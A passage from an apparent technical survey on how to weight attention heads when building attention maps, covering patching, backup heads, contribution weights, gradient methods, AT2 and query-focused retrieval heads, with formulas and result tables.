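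$$\text{IE}_h = \frac{m(x) - m\big(x;\; O_h \leftarrow O_h(x')\big)}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

The value is 0 if swapping this one head leaves the measure unchanged, and 1 if it moves the measure all the way to its value for $x'$. Tan and colleagues kept the outputs of all later attention layers fixed, so the formula leaves out any effect the head has through later heads.

Some heads matter because they supply information to other heads. To find them, Tan and colleagues used path patching, which passes a head's swapped output only to the important heads already found and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. They repeated this step with the newly found heads and, after about two rounds, found no further important heads.

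Of the model's 448 heads, 29 (6.5%) had an average importance of at least 0.01 over several text lengths, and 407 were below 0.005. The 0.01 threshold is low, since it counts a head as critical if it accounts for just 1% of the effect. But a second experiment confirmed that the ranking finds heads the model depends on. Swapping the outputs of the top 1% or so of heads reduced retrieval from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while swapping those of the same number of random heads left it nearly perfect.

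Importance was also uneven within layers. Tan and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads in a layer are equally important and approaches 1 if one head has all the importance. It averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.92. Ten layers contained both critical heads and several replaceable ones, so their head-averaged maps mix the two. In most layers, at least one pair of heads produced output vectors almost at right angles to each other, even though all heads in a layer receive the same input.

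The 29 heads are not a fixed set, even for retrieval. The critical heads were most consistent across tests where the hidden fact was a number, and less consistent when it was a long random identifier, so Tan and colleagues combined the results of five tests. The set of top heads stayed fairly stable as the text got longer, but their exact ranks shifted, so choosing a set of heads is safer than trusting the precise size of each coefficient.

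Tan and colleagues then converted three quarters of the heads to the more efficient attention and retrained the model. When they kept ordinary attention in the most important heads, the model found single facts in 98.7% of the tests within its normal text length. When they instead chose which heads to keep at random from across the model, it found them in 59.4%. On six easier language tests, the two versions scored 62.7% and 62.4%, so the choice of heads hardly mattered there.

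The ranking was a less reliable guide to how many heads are enough. Keeping ordinary attention in 10% of the heads, more than the 29 critical ones, cut accuracy on a harder retrieval test from 38.4% to 18.7%. At 12.5%, accuracy on this test was 17.9% when Tan and colleagues kept strictly the top-ranked heads, and 26.7% when they kept at least one head in every layer. So the heads with the highest individual scores were not the best set to keep. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the scores are incomplete or their retraining doesn't work well with so few heads.

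### Backup heads

Measuring heads one at a time is also difficult because a model can react to the loss of a head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a clear case in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Three "name mover" heads at the end of the circuit attend from the last token to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output.

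Other heads copy the name only when the name movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues call these heads backup name movers, and researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Unlike duplicate heads, backup heads do not normally do this job in the intact model.

Suppose that a name mover adds 3 points to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and that a backup head in a later layer adds nothing as long as the name mover works but 2 points once it is gone. Different experiments then give different answers:

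| Intervention | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Mask the name mover | 1 |
| Mask the backup head | 0 |
| Mask both | 3 |
| Mask the name mover and hold the backup head's output fixed | 3 |

Masking the name mover alone understates its contribution by two thirds. Masking both heads reveals the full 3 points but doesn't show which head supplied them. The last row is the most useful for an attention map of the original run, because it attributes all 3 points to the name mover and none to the backup head, which was inactive.

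This is why Tan and colleagues hold later attention outputs fixed. They still warn that backup heads can make single-head scores too low and the rankings noisy, and they rely on the joint swaps to confirm the set as a whole.

However, holding later heads fixed can hide the effects of earlier ones. The circuit in GPT-2 also contains four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" by changing their queries. An experiment that freezes the name movers would miss this effect because it acts through their attention. Path patching can recover it, which is why Wang and colleagues developed the technique.

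The circuit also has two heads that attend to the names much as the name movers do but write the opposite into the output, making the correct name less likely. An attention table shows the same kind of link for both types of head. Importance scores that ignore the sign of a head's effect, such as the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, would give both types a positive weight. The resulting map would correctly show that these two heads use "Mary", but it would hide that they make that name less likely.

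A head in this circuit also has its role only at certain positions. The name movers, for example, act at the last token. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of its pairs of a head and a position. A single coefficient per head applies to every row of the attention table, including rows where the head does nothing relevant.

Which heads seem important also depends on how they are switched off. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its usual output. They instead replaced the output with the head's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to produce but keeps whatever is common to all the sentences, such as that a name comes next. A head that supplies only this common information could seem important with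 the first method and unimportant with the second.

### Different tasks share some heads

One set of weights can serve several tasks only if the same heads matter for all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*. They trained a BERT model on five tasks at once and ranked its heads for each task by the gradient score. Then they removed the top 30% of heads for one task, all at the same time, and measured accuracy on all five. The tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), whether two questions mean the same thing (paraphrase), whether a sentence answers a question (answers), what a news story is about (topics), and whether a film review is positive (reviews).

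| Heads removed | Inference | Paraphrase | Answers | Topics | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 94.5 | 92.1 |
| Random 30% | 80.7 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 93.7 | 91.2 |
| Top 30% for inference | 58.2 | 71.5 | 61.4 | 92.0 | 85.3 |
| Top 30% for paraphrase | 62.5 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| Top 30% for answers | 59.3 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Top 30% for topics | 65.9 | 76.3 | 69.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
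| Top 30% for reviews | 69.5 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 |

Each task's score fell most when its own top heads were removed. The differences between the first three tasks, which all compare two sentences, are small, so one set of weights might work reasonably well for all three. It would work badly for topic classification, where removing the heads for inference lowered the score by only 2.5 points, while removing the task's own heads lowered it by 14.5.

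The table also shows that the tasks share some important heads. Removing the top heads for any one task hurt performance on every task more than removing random heads did. Even removing the top heads for film reviews lowered the inference score to 69.5%, compared with 80.7% when random heads were removed.

Li and colleagues measure specialization by the share of the full model's accuracy that a task keeps when heads are removed. They subtract the share it keeps after losing its own heads from the average share it keeps after losing other tasks' heads, and they consider specialization distinct when the difference is at least 10 percentage points. The difference averaged 7.3 points across the five tasks, although it exceeded 10 in some models trained on only two tasks. The more similar two tasks were, the smaller the difference. It was also mostly small when they left BERT's own weights unchanged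 and trained only the final layers, so training on the tasks seems to create much of the specialization.

These figures come from fairly small models trained for classification, and Li and colleagues removed almost a third of the heads at once. That brought accuracy on the answer task close to the 50% that guessing would achieve, which leaves little room for further differences. They regard their results as a lower bound on specialization, because a better importance score or removing heads in smaller steps might separate the tasks more clearly.

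### The same task in other words

Heads can change roles even when the task stays the same. *Start Making Sense(s)* examined how two Pythia language models determine the meaning of ambiguous nouns, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smaller model, with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 gave the adjective an average attention weight of 0.76 and seemed to specialize in this task. But when the sentence read "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it had largely been following word position.

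A second head in the same layer still attended to the adjective. But when the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to it were almost all different, and most were in layer 6. Weights fitted to the adjective sentences would have missed these links.

The larger model, with 410 million parameters, had several heads that attended to the clue regardless of its position or part of speech. A fixed weight is easier to justify for these heads. But disabling them had about a thirtieth of the effect of disabling the two layer 3 heads in the smaller model. The study measured the effect by how well the model's representations of a word matched people's judgments of whether the word had the same meaning in two sentences.

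Part of the gap arises because a smaller share of heads was disabled in the larger model, six of 384 (under 2%) compared with two of 24 (8%) in the small one. Overlap between heads is another likely reason. The study also set the heads' query and key matrices to zero instead of removing the heads entirely, so their attention no longer depended on the content of the tokens, but they still added something to the output.

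Which heads matter most can change during training. In the small model, disabling one of the two layer 3 heads did more harm early on, but disabling the other did more harm later. Head weights measured on one saved version of a model may therefore not fit an earlier or later one.

### Attending to a word, needing it and benefiting from it

*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) separates three meanings of a head's function. The first is that the head attends to a certain word, which the attention weights show. The second is that the model's accuracy depends on this attention, which can be tested by forcing the head to give the word only 1% of its attention and checking whether accuracy falls. The third is that accuracy would improve if the head attended to the word more, which can be tested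 by forcing that share to 99% and checking whether accuracy rises.

Maka and colleagues studied translations that depend on earlier sentences, for example because a pronoun has to agree with an earlier noun. A model passes if it gives the correct translation a higher probability than versions with one wrong word. The analysis covers four models and 50 combinations of model, language and type of problem. Because they couldn't force every head in every case, they used gradients to pick the most promising ones and mainly tested the 99% setting.

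A head that is important in one of the three senses may not be important in the others. In EuroLLM-1.7B, head 9 of layer 14 strongly linked the ambiguous word in the translation to its counterpart in the source sentence. Maka and colleagues varied this attention from 1% to 99%, and accuracy never changed significantly. Judged by weight alone, this head would look like an ideal choice for an attention map. The researchers suspect that other heads with the same link, such as one in the next layer, compensate, but they did not change those heads together to check.

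Other heads were useful in many settings, including two in layer 18 of the same model that improved accuracy across different word pairs, languages and kinds of ambiguity. Gender problems in different target languages shared many heads when measured by attention, but far fewer when measured by gains in accuracy. For English auxiliaries, the overlap was large on both measures.

Whether a head appears to matter can depend on which score is used. Maka and colleagues trained one head to attend more to the word that resolves the pronoun. Accuracy on pronouns rose by 2.7 percentage points from 83.1%, while BLEU, which scores whole translations, fell from 21.41 to 21.33. Few words in a text depend on earlier sentences, so they have little effect on BLEU. On the Mary and John task, the model was already right 99.9% of the time, so a head could hardly improve accuracy, but forcing one head's attention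 still raised the logit difference by more than 57%.

### What a head weight has to state

A weight of 0.2 for a head means little without a description of the experiment behind it. The description has to name the task and the texts, since a head that finds numbers may not find identifiers, and a head that links an adjective to a noun may only be responding to word position. It also has to name the measure and say whether the weight represents attention, the damage from removing the head, or possible improvement. If the researchers removed heads, it has to say whether they removed them singly or together, what they put in place of the missing output, and whether later heads could change in response.

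Tan's 29 heads are those in Qwen3-1.7B that change the logit difference for a hidden fact by at least 1%, averaged over several text lengths, when their outputs are swapped one head at a time with later attention held fixed. Weights obtained this way are a reasonable starting point for mapping how that model answers a question about a long document. The results for Mistral-7B suggest that the same kind of heads may hardly matter when the model answers directly from memory, so weights for that case would need a new experiment.

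## Weighted maps tested by removing tokens

To check whether an attention map with unequal head weights is better than the plain average, researchers commonly rank a text's tokens by each map, remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how much the model's output changes. The better map is the one whose top tokens change the output more when removed. This test doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which tokens should matter, and it works equally well for maps that use more than one fixed weight per head. The alternatives to averaging tested this way take their weights from the vectors heads produce, from gradients, or from removal experiments on other texts.

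### Using the vectors that heads produce

The head-averaged map leaves out the value-output maps, so one way to improve it is to put them back. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed norm-based attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales:

$$n^h_{ij} = a^h_{ij}\,\lVert v^h_j\rVert$$

As before, $v^h_j$ is the vector that head $h$ produces from token $j$ with its value-output map. Adding these values over heads requires no separate head weights, because heads that produce longer vectors already count for more. The weighted lengths in the earlier eight-head example were values of this kind.

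To take direction into account as well as length, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how far each vector points in the direction of the output it helps to form. Within a single head, the contribution weight of token $j$ is

$$\check c^{\,h}_{ij} = \frac{\langle o^h_i,\; a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\rangle}{\lVert o^h_i\rVert^2}, \qquad o^h_i = \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product and $o^h_i$ is the head's output. The contribution weights of all tokens sum to 1, because the vectors add up to the output. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, which means that a token pushes against the output's direction.

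The version for comparing heads uses the output of the whole layer, $o_i = \sum_h o^h_i$:

$$\hat c^{\,h}_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a^h_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert v^h_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i, v^h_j)$$

These weights sum to 1 across all heads and tokens. A head gets small weights if its output vector is short or points in a different direction from the layer's output. Summing the weights over heads gives one number per pair of tokens, so the result can directly replace a head-averaged map.

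Suppose a head attends to a sink and to two other tokens, $p$ and $q$, and produces the vectors $(-0.1,\,0)$, $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,2)$ from them. With the attention weights below, its output is $(0.24,\,0.20)$.

| Token | Attention weight | Norm-based attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | 0.06 | −0.15 |
| $p$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| $q$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

By attention weight, the sink ranks first. Norm-based attention puts it last, and the contribution weight also reveals that it partly cancels $p$.

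Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B: attention weights, norm-based attention, norm-based attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight across heads. They scored each token in each head by averaging the measure over all positions that can attend to it. Then they went through the layers in order, set the highest-scoring vectors to zero and recorded how much the model's perplexity rose. In a second test they removed the lowest-scoring vectors instead, which should do little harm if the scores are good. The texts were math word problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

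Contribution weights gave the best ranking in nearly every condition. Norm-based attention did better than attention weights alone. Dividing by the output's length improved the ranking slightly, and including direction improved it the most. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on MMLU and other tests at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined what was removed. The advantage was smaller when Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked vectors across all layers at once, and it did not hold in every condition.

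The results support including the vectors in a map, but they don't show how much worse a head-averaged map would have done, because the experiment doesn't test averaging directly. All four measures score each head separately, and setting one vector to zero stops one head from using a token while other heads may still use it.

### Whether a sink counts as important

The comparison also depends on how one treats attention sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone initially kept all sinks, which they identified by a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the marker that begins the text. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models fail at once, because many of these tokens were sinks. When they ranked tokens by contribution weights instead, performance declined gradually.

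By the test's rule, a larger drop means a better ranking, so attention weights would have done better here. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count the larger drop against attention weights because sinks carry almost no meaning. That is reasonable if the aim is to find the words a model used. But they made that judgment before the comparison, and the removal test alone cannot show whether a sink belongs at the top of a map.

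Sinks also seem to do more than absorb unneeded attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention but only 14% of the contribution weight. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 24%. Norm-based attention, which ignores direction, gave the token 15% in the smaller model, so taking direction into account does not always reduce a sink's share. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), while the other tokens' vectors pointed in slightly similar directions (about 0.2). Shrinking the first token's vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily raised perplexity.

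Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink cancels small contributions that would otherwise build up from many weakly attended tokens. If they are right, a link to a sink is weak evidence of what content a token has taken in, but deleting the sink from a map hides part of how the layer works.

They also measured how well an attention weight predicts a contribution weight, alone and combined with the other factors in the formula. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation explained, for Llama-3.1-8B on web pages. The product of all three factors would give an $R^2$ of exactly 1.

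| Predictor | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × direction | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × direction | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For ordinary tokens, the attention weight explains less than half of the variation, and direction adds much more than length. For the first token, the attention weight explains almost none of it. The values for math problems were similar.

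Contribution weights describe the output of one attention layer, which may not reflect what determines the model's answer. A small component of that output, at right angles to the rest, could determine which of two words the model outputs. Finding such components requires a measure calculated backward from the answer, such as a gradient.

### What gradients add in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exact formulas for a model with one attention layer that classifies texts as positive or negative. A special token attends to the whole text through $H$ heads. Each head computes its result vector $r^h$, and a final linear layer turns this into a number using a coefficient vector $u_h$. The model's score is the mean of these numbers:

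$$f = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h u_h\cdot r^h, \qquad r^h = \sum_t a^h_t\, v^h_t$$

Here $v^h_t$ is the ordinary value vector of token $t$, and the text counts as positive if $f$ is above zero. Readers of attention would usually score token $t$ by the mean or the maximum of $a^h_t$ over heads. Neither takes account of $u_h$ or $v^h_t$. The gradient with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ includes both:

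$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a^h_t\left[(W^h_V)^{\top} u_h + \frac{u_h\cdot(v^h_t - r^h)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(W^h_K)^{\top} q^h\right]$$

Here $W^h_V$ and $W^h_K$ are the head's value and key matrices (written to multiply vectors from the left), and $q^h$ is the special token's query. The first term in the brackets captures how changing a token changes the information that heads take from it. The second captures how the change affects the amount of attention the token receives, which matters only if the token's value vector differs from the head's current result.

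Both terms are multiplied by the attention weight, so gradients and mean attention should agree to some extent. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that mean attention correlates with scores that average the gradient's entries or sum their absolute values, but that the maximum over heads does not. They warn that even the agreement with the mean may disappear in deeper models.

The expression in brackets can differ between heads, but the mean doesn't account for this. Suppose two heads each give a token a weight of 0.8, and the product $u_h\cdot v^h_t$ is 1 in one head and −1 in the other. The two contributions cancel, so the token adds nothing to the score, but its mean and maximum attention are both 0.8.

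Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a text that their model classified by sentiment. The mean and the maximum both ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other five methods did. All seven methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only two showed that its effect was negative.

One of these two was LIME, which replaces random words with a marker for an unknown word and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For long texts in which every token is different, Lopardo and colleagues prove that LIME's coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

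$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2H}\sum_h u_h\cdot\big(a^h_t\, v^h_t - a^h_{*t}\, v^h_{*t}\big)$$

where the star denotes the attention weight and value vector of the marker at the same position. LIME therefore measures the difference between a word and its replacement. A word that the model uses can still have a coefficient near zero if the marker happens to contribute about the same. The choice of replacement can affect the result of any test that substitutes something for the removed token.

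These proofs hold for a single layer without residual connections or a feed-forward network. They show that mean and maximum attention can be wrong even in a very simple transformer, but not how often they are wrong in a large one.

### Gradients as head weights

In 2021, Chefer and colleagues proposed a method that uses the gradient with respect to each attention weight. They multiply the weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

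$$g_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\left(0,\; a^h_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a^h_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the model's score for the answer being explained. The formula still takes a plain mean over heads, but the gradient weights each head separately for every pair of tokens. A head can therefore have a high weight for one pair and a low weight for another, which is impossible with a fixed coefficient per head.

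In Lopardo's model, this product is exactly what the token adds to the score through head $h$. If the other weights stay fixed, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a^h_t$ is $u_h\cdot v^h_t/H$, and multiplying it by the attention weight gives the token's contribution. Setting negative products to zero loses some of this accuracy. In the example with two opposing heads, only the positive contribution remains, so the token ranks high even though its total effect is zero. The resulting map shows evidence for an answer but not against it. In a deeper model, the product is only an estimate based on small changes.

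*GMAR* uses gradients to compute one weight per head. It adds up the absolute values of the gradients for each head (the L1 version) or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 version):

$$w_h = \frac{G_h}{\sum_{h'} G_{h'}}, \qquad G_h = \sum |g| \;\;\text{or}\;\; \sqrt{\sum g^2}$$

Here $g$ runs over the gradients that belong to head $h$. The weighted heads then replace the plain mean in attention rollout. Because the sign of the gradient doesn't matter, a head that lowers the model's score can count as much as one that raises it. The published algorithm also appears to use the same set of weights in every layer, which is hard to justify because head 3 in one layer, for example, doesn't correspond to head 3 in another.

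The evaluation used a large vision transformer trained further on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The first two measures are the average percentage drop in the model's confidence when it was given only what the map highlighted, and the percentage of images for which its confidence rose. The other two, insertion and deletion, track the model's confidence as pixels are added or removed in the order the map ranks them. A good map should have a high insertion value and a low deletion value.

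| Method | Confidence drop (lower is better) | Images with higher confidence (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |

Both versions of GMAR did better than plain rollout on every measure, although the gain in insertion was tiny. Grad-CAM, an older gradient method developed for other image networks, had the best results on two of the four measures. Gradients seem to help, but the experiment covers one model and one dataset and reports no error margins. GMAR also has an adjustable strength for the residual connection, which plain rollout lacks, so part of the improvement may come from that adjustment rather than from the head weights.

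### Learning one coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn head weights from the effects of removing tokens. Their attribution method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives a score to each part of a prompt. They call these parts sources, and a source can be a token, a sentence or a whole passage. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, AT2 adds up the attention to all tokens of a source $s$ and averages this sum over the tokens of the answer $Y$:

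$$A_{lh}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y}\sum_{j\in s} a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

The score of the source is then

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, which stays the same for every text. Training starts with all coefficients equal and positive, so the initial scores rank sources in the same order as attention averaged over all heads and layers. AT2 differs from average attention only in its coefficients, so comparing the two directly tests uniform averaging.

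To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and removed a random set of tokens from each one 32 times, giving each token a 50% chance of removal. They removed a token by hiding its position from all heads in all layers, so the model also lost anything that earlier layers had stored there. After each removal, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would still generate the original text, treating each sentence of the answer separately.

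AT2 predicts the effect of a removal by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens. Training adjusts the coefficients so that these sums correlate as closely as possible with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This quantity suits a linear prediction better than the probability $p$ because it can take any value, while $p$ must lie between 0 and 1. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so only the relative sizes of the coefficients matter. A coefficient can be negative, in which case more attention from that head lowers a source's score.

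Removing many tokens at once helps when a text contains the same information twice. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the model to give its answer. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so single removals would suggest that neither matters. With random removals, the model always gives its answer when the first sentence is kept, but only half the time when it is removed. The same is true of the second sentence, so both get credit. Backup heads cause the same problem as repeated information when researchers mask one head at a time.

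### How AT2 compares with average attention

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on parts of a supplied text and on a reasoning model's "thoughts", the intermediate text it writes before its final answer. They trained one version of AT2 on data from the same task as the test and another on general data.

| Sources | Models | Test datasets | General training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini | CNN DailyMail, Hotpot QA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO | Dolly 15k |
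| Thoughts, and supplied text if there was any | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | DROP, Global Opinions QA | AGIEval |

The tests cover news summaries, questions about web pages and encyclopedia articles, reasoning about paragraphs, and opinions on world affairs. Each dataset supplied 400 test examples. The team scored every sentence of an answer separately, using both tokens and sentences as sources.

They used two metrics. The first is the top-5 drop, which is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the five highest-scoring sources are removed:

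$$\text{drop} = \ln p(Y\mid X) - \ln p(Y\mid X\ \text{without its top 5 sources})$$

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability drops by 2.3. This metric depends only on which sources a method ranks highest. The second metric, the linear datamodeling score, tests the scores of all sources. It removes random sets of sources many times, predicts the model's behavior each time by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A method that finds the five most important sources but ranks the rest badly can do well on the first metric and poorly on the second.

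AT2 was compared with average attention, a score based on the size of gradients, and example-specific models. An example-specific model fits a separate coefficient for every source in one text, using the results of 32, 64, 128 or 256 random removals from that text. Its regression method pushes most coefficients to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. With enough removals, it comes close to the best that a linear score can achieve, but the removals and fitting must be repeated for every new text.

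AT2 consistently did better than average attention and the gradient score. It performed about as well as example-specific models that used a substantial number of removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did quite poorly. Its coefficients came from removing single tokens, but they also worked well for whole sentences.

The earlier football example also used Phi-3.5-mini. In that example, AT2 and the example-specific model with 256 removals both gave high scores to tokens related to the answer, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

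The same happened with a summary of an article about Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Average attention gave one of its highest scores to a sentence that mentioned a possible sequel to "50 Shades of Grey", a film the summary does not mention. AT2 and the example-specific model both gave that sentence less than a fifth of the top score. Since the example-specific model measures the effects of removing text from the article itself, this is good evidence of a false link, at least for sentences.

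Average attention can also work well. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, Cohen-Wang and other colleagues found that it was the best of the attention-based methods. It came close to example-specific models for some language models but was very inaccurate for others. On an article about an online gambling firm, average attention and AT2 highlighted largely the same passages for Llama-3.1-8B.

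The learned coefficients may help explain the difference between models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest are concentrated in the middle layers, so an average over all layers includes many heads that AT2 largely ignores. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are spread more evenly. However, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B has a similarly even spread, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test whether the distribution of coefficients determines how well averaging works.

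Part of AT2's advantage over average attention comes from the design of the experiment, because AT2 learns from the same kind of removal effects that the test measures. On its training data, the best set of coefficients can't do worse than equal ones, because equal coefficients are among the options. The more informative results are the size of the gap on Phi-3.5-mini and AT2's continued advantage on new texts.

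Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could help the model answer questions. Each question in Hotpot QA comes with several passages, only two of which are needed for the answer. The researchers kept the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them with average attention or with an example-specific model based on 32 removals. The test compared the model's answers on 4,000 examples with the correct ones, so it provides some support for AT2 that doesn't rely on measuring removal effects.

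### Transfer to new texts

Coefficients learned from general data worked about as well as those learned from the test task. The general examples that used a supplied text resembled the tests, because they also consisted of summaries, information extraction and questions about the text. A head that finds relevant passages could be useful for all of them, so the result is consistent with the evidence that different tasks rely on different heads. It doesn't show that the same coefficients would work for tasks such as translation or resolving pronouns.

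AT2 also gives each head a fixed coefficient for the whole task, even if the head is informative in one sentence and attends to noise in the next. Clark and colleagues encountered the same limitation with grammatical relations in BERT. AT2's strong results suggest that this limitation matters less for finding influential passages than for identifying the precise link between two words.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to images. For each passage of a model's answer and each region of an image, it computes a separate average attention weight for each head. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads yields 1,152 weights, which an estimator uses to predict the effect of removing the region. AT2 sums the attention over a source's tokens, which tends to favor larger sources, whereas this method divides that sum by the region's size. The estimator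 is trained only on cases where the model's final answer was correct, so its predictions may be less reliable when the answer is wrong.

### Cost and unusual inputs

Training AT2 with 2,000 examples and 32 removals each takes 64,000 forward passes of the language model. The same number of passes would be enough to fit example-specific models for 2,000 texts with 32 removals each, or for 250 texts with 256. Training AT2 is therefore worthwhile for someone analysing many texts with one language model, but not for someone studying a single answer. Each language model also needs its own coefficients. Cohen-Wang's *AT2*, the documentation of a free software package, offers ready-made coefficients for a few popular models, so users of those models don't have to train their own.

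Once the coefficients exist, scoring a new text takes little compute. Some fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so AT2 has to recompute the part it needs. Even with this extra step, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass of Llama-3.1-8B.

Attention weights also limit what AT2 can find. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that its scores do not capture interactions between tokens, such as two sentences that matter only in combination. The weights also reflect all the likely next words, not only the one the model generates. If "cat" has a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so a passage about dogs can get a high score even when the model writes "cat".

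A more general problem is that removing tokens creates inputs unlike those the model normally sees. When each token has a 50% chance of removal, a ten-token sentence stays intact only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from the damaged text rather than the loss of particular information. Lopardo and colleagues list such inputs among the known weaknesses of methods that rely on altered texts. Setting vectors to zero, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did, is also artificial, because heads still attend to tokens that no longer contribute anything. A map can match the effects of one kind of removal better than those of another.

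The researchers who proposed contribution weights, GMAR and AT2 tested their own methods and chose the rivals. The tests of contribution weights omitted a head-averaged map, and those of AT2 omitted norm-based attention. GMAR was compared only with plain rollout and Grad-CAM. These experiments therefore do not show which method is best. AT2 provides the strongest evidence against uniform averaging because its comparison changes only the coefficients, but that evidence applies mainly to Phi-3.5-mini.

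## Chosen heads tested against known answers

Removal tests check an attention map against the model's own behavior. Researchers can also check it against labels that don't depend on any particular model. If a question comes with 50 passages and an annotator has marked the one that answers it, a good map should show strong attention from the question to that passage. This test leaves the text intact, but it only works for links that people can mark in advance, and a map can match the labels without showing what the model used.

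### From a question to the right passage

Most of this evidence comes from search. A conventional search engine picks candidate passages, and a language model then reads all of them, followed by the question. In-Context Re-ranking (ICR) reorders the passages by the attention they receive from the question, summed over all the model's heads. This gives the same ranking as averaging the attention across all the heads.

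Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, kept this procedure but used only a small set of heads, which they call QRHEAD. In head $h$, passage $d$ gets the following score for question $q$:

$$s_h(q,d) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\,\sum_{j\in d} a^h_{ij}$$

Here $i$ runs over the tokens of the question and $j$ over those of the passage. To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues computed this score for the passages that annotators had marked as relevant (the gold passages), averaged it over a set of example questions, and kept the heads with the highest averages. They kept 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama-3.1-70B, discarding most of the heads in each model. They then ranked new passages by the mean of $s_h$ over the chosen heads, giving each head equal weight.

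Both methods also correct for attention that a passage would receive regardless of the question. They run the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the resulting scores. This should remove much of the attention to sinks, so the comparison between the two methods mainly reflects the choice of heads.

The LongMemEval test has questions about a chat history of about 115,000 tokens, which Zhang and colleagues split into rounds of one user message and one reply. They chose the heads on 70 questions that need a single piece of evidence, then tested them on other questions that need several. They used the same heads for CLIPPER, which involves checking claims against whole books, treating each chapter as a passage. The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant passages that a method ranks in the top five (LongMemEval) or top three (CLIPPER).

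| Model | LongMemEval, all heads | LongMemEval, QRHEAD | CLIPPER, all heads | CLIPPER, QRHEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.8 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 87.9 |
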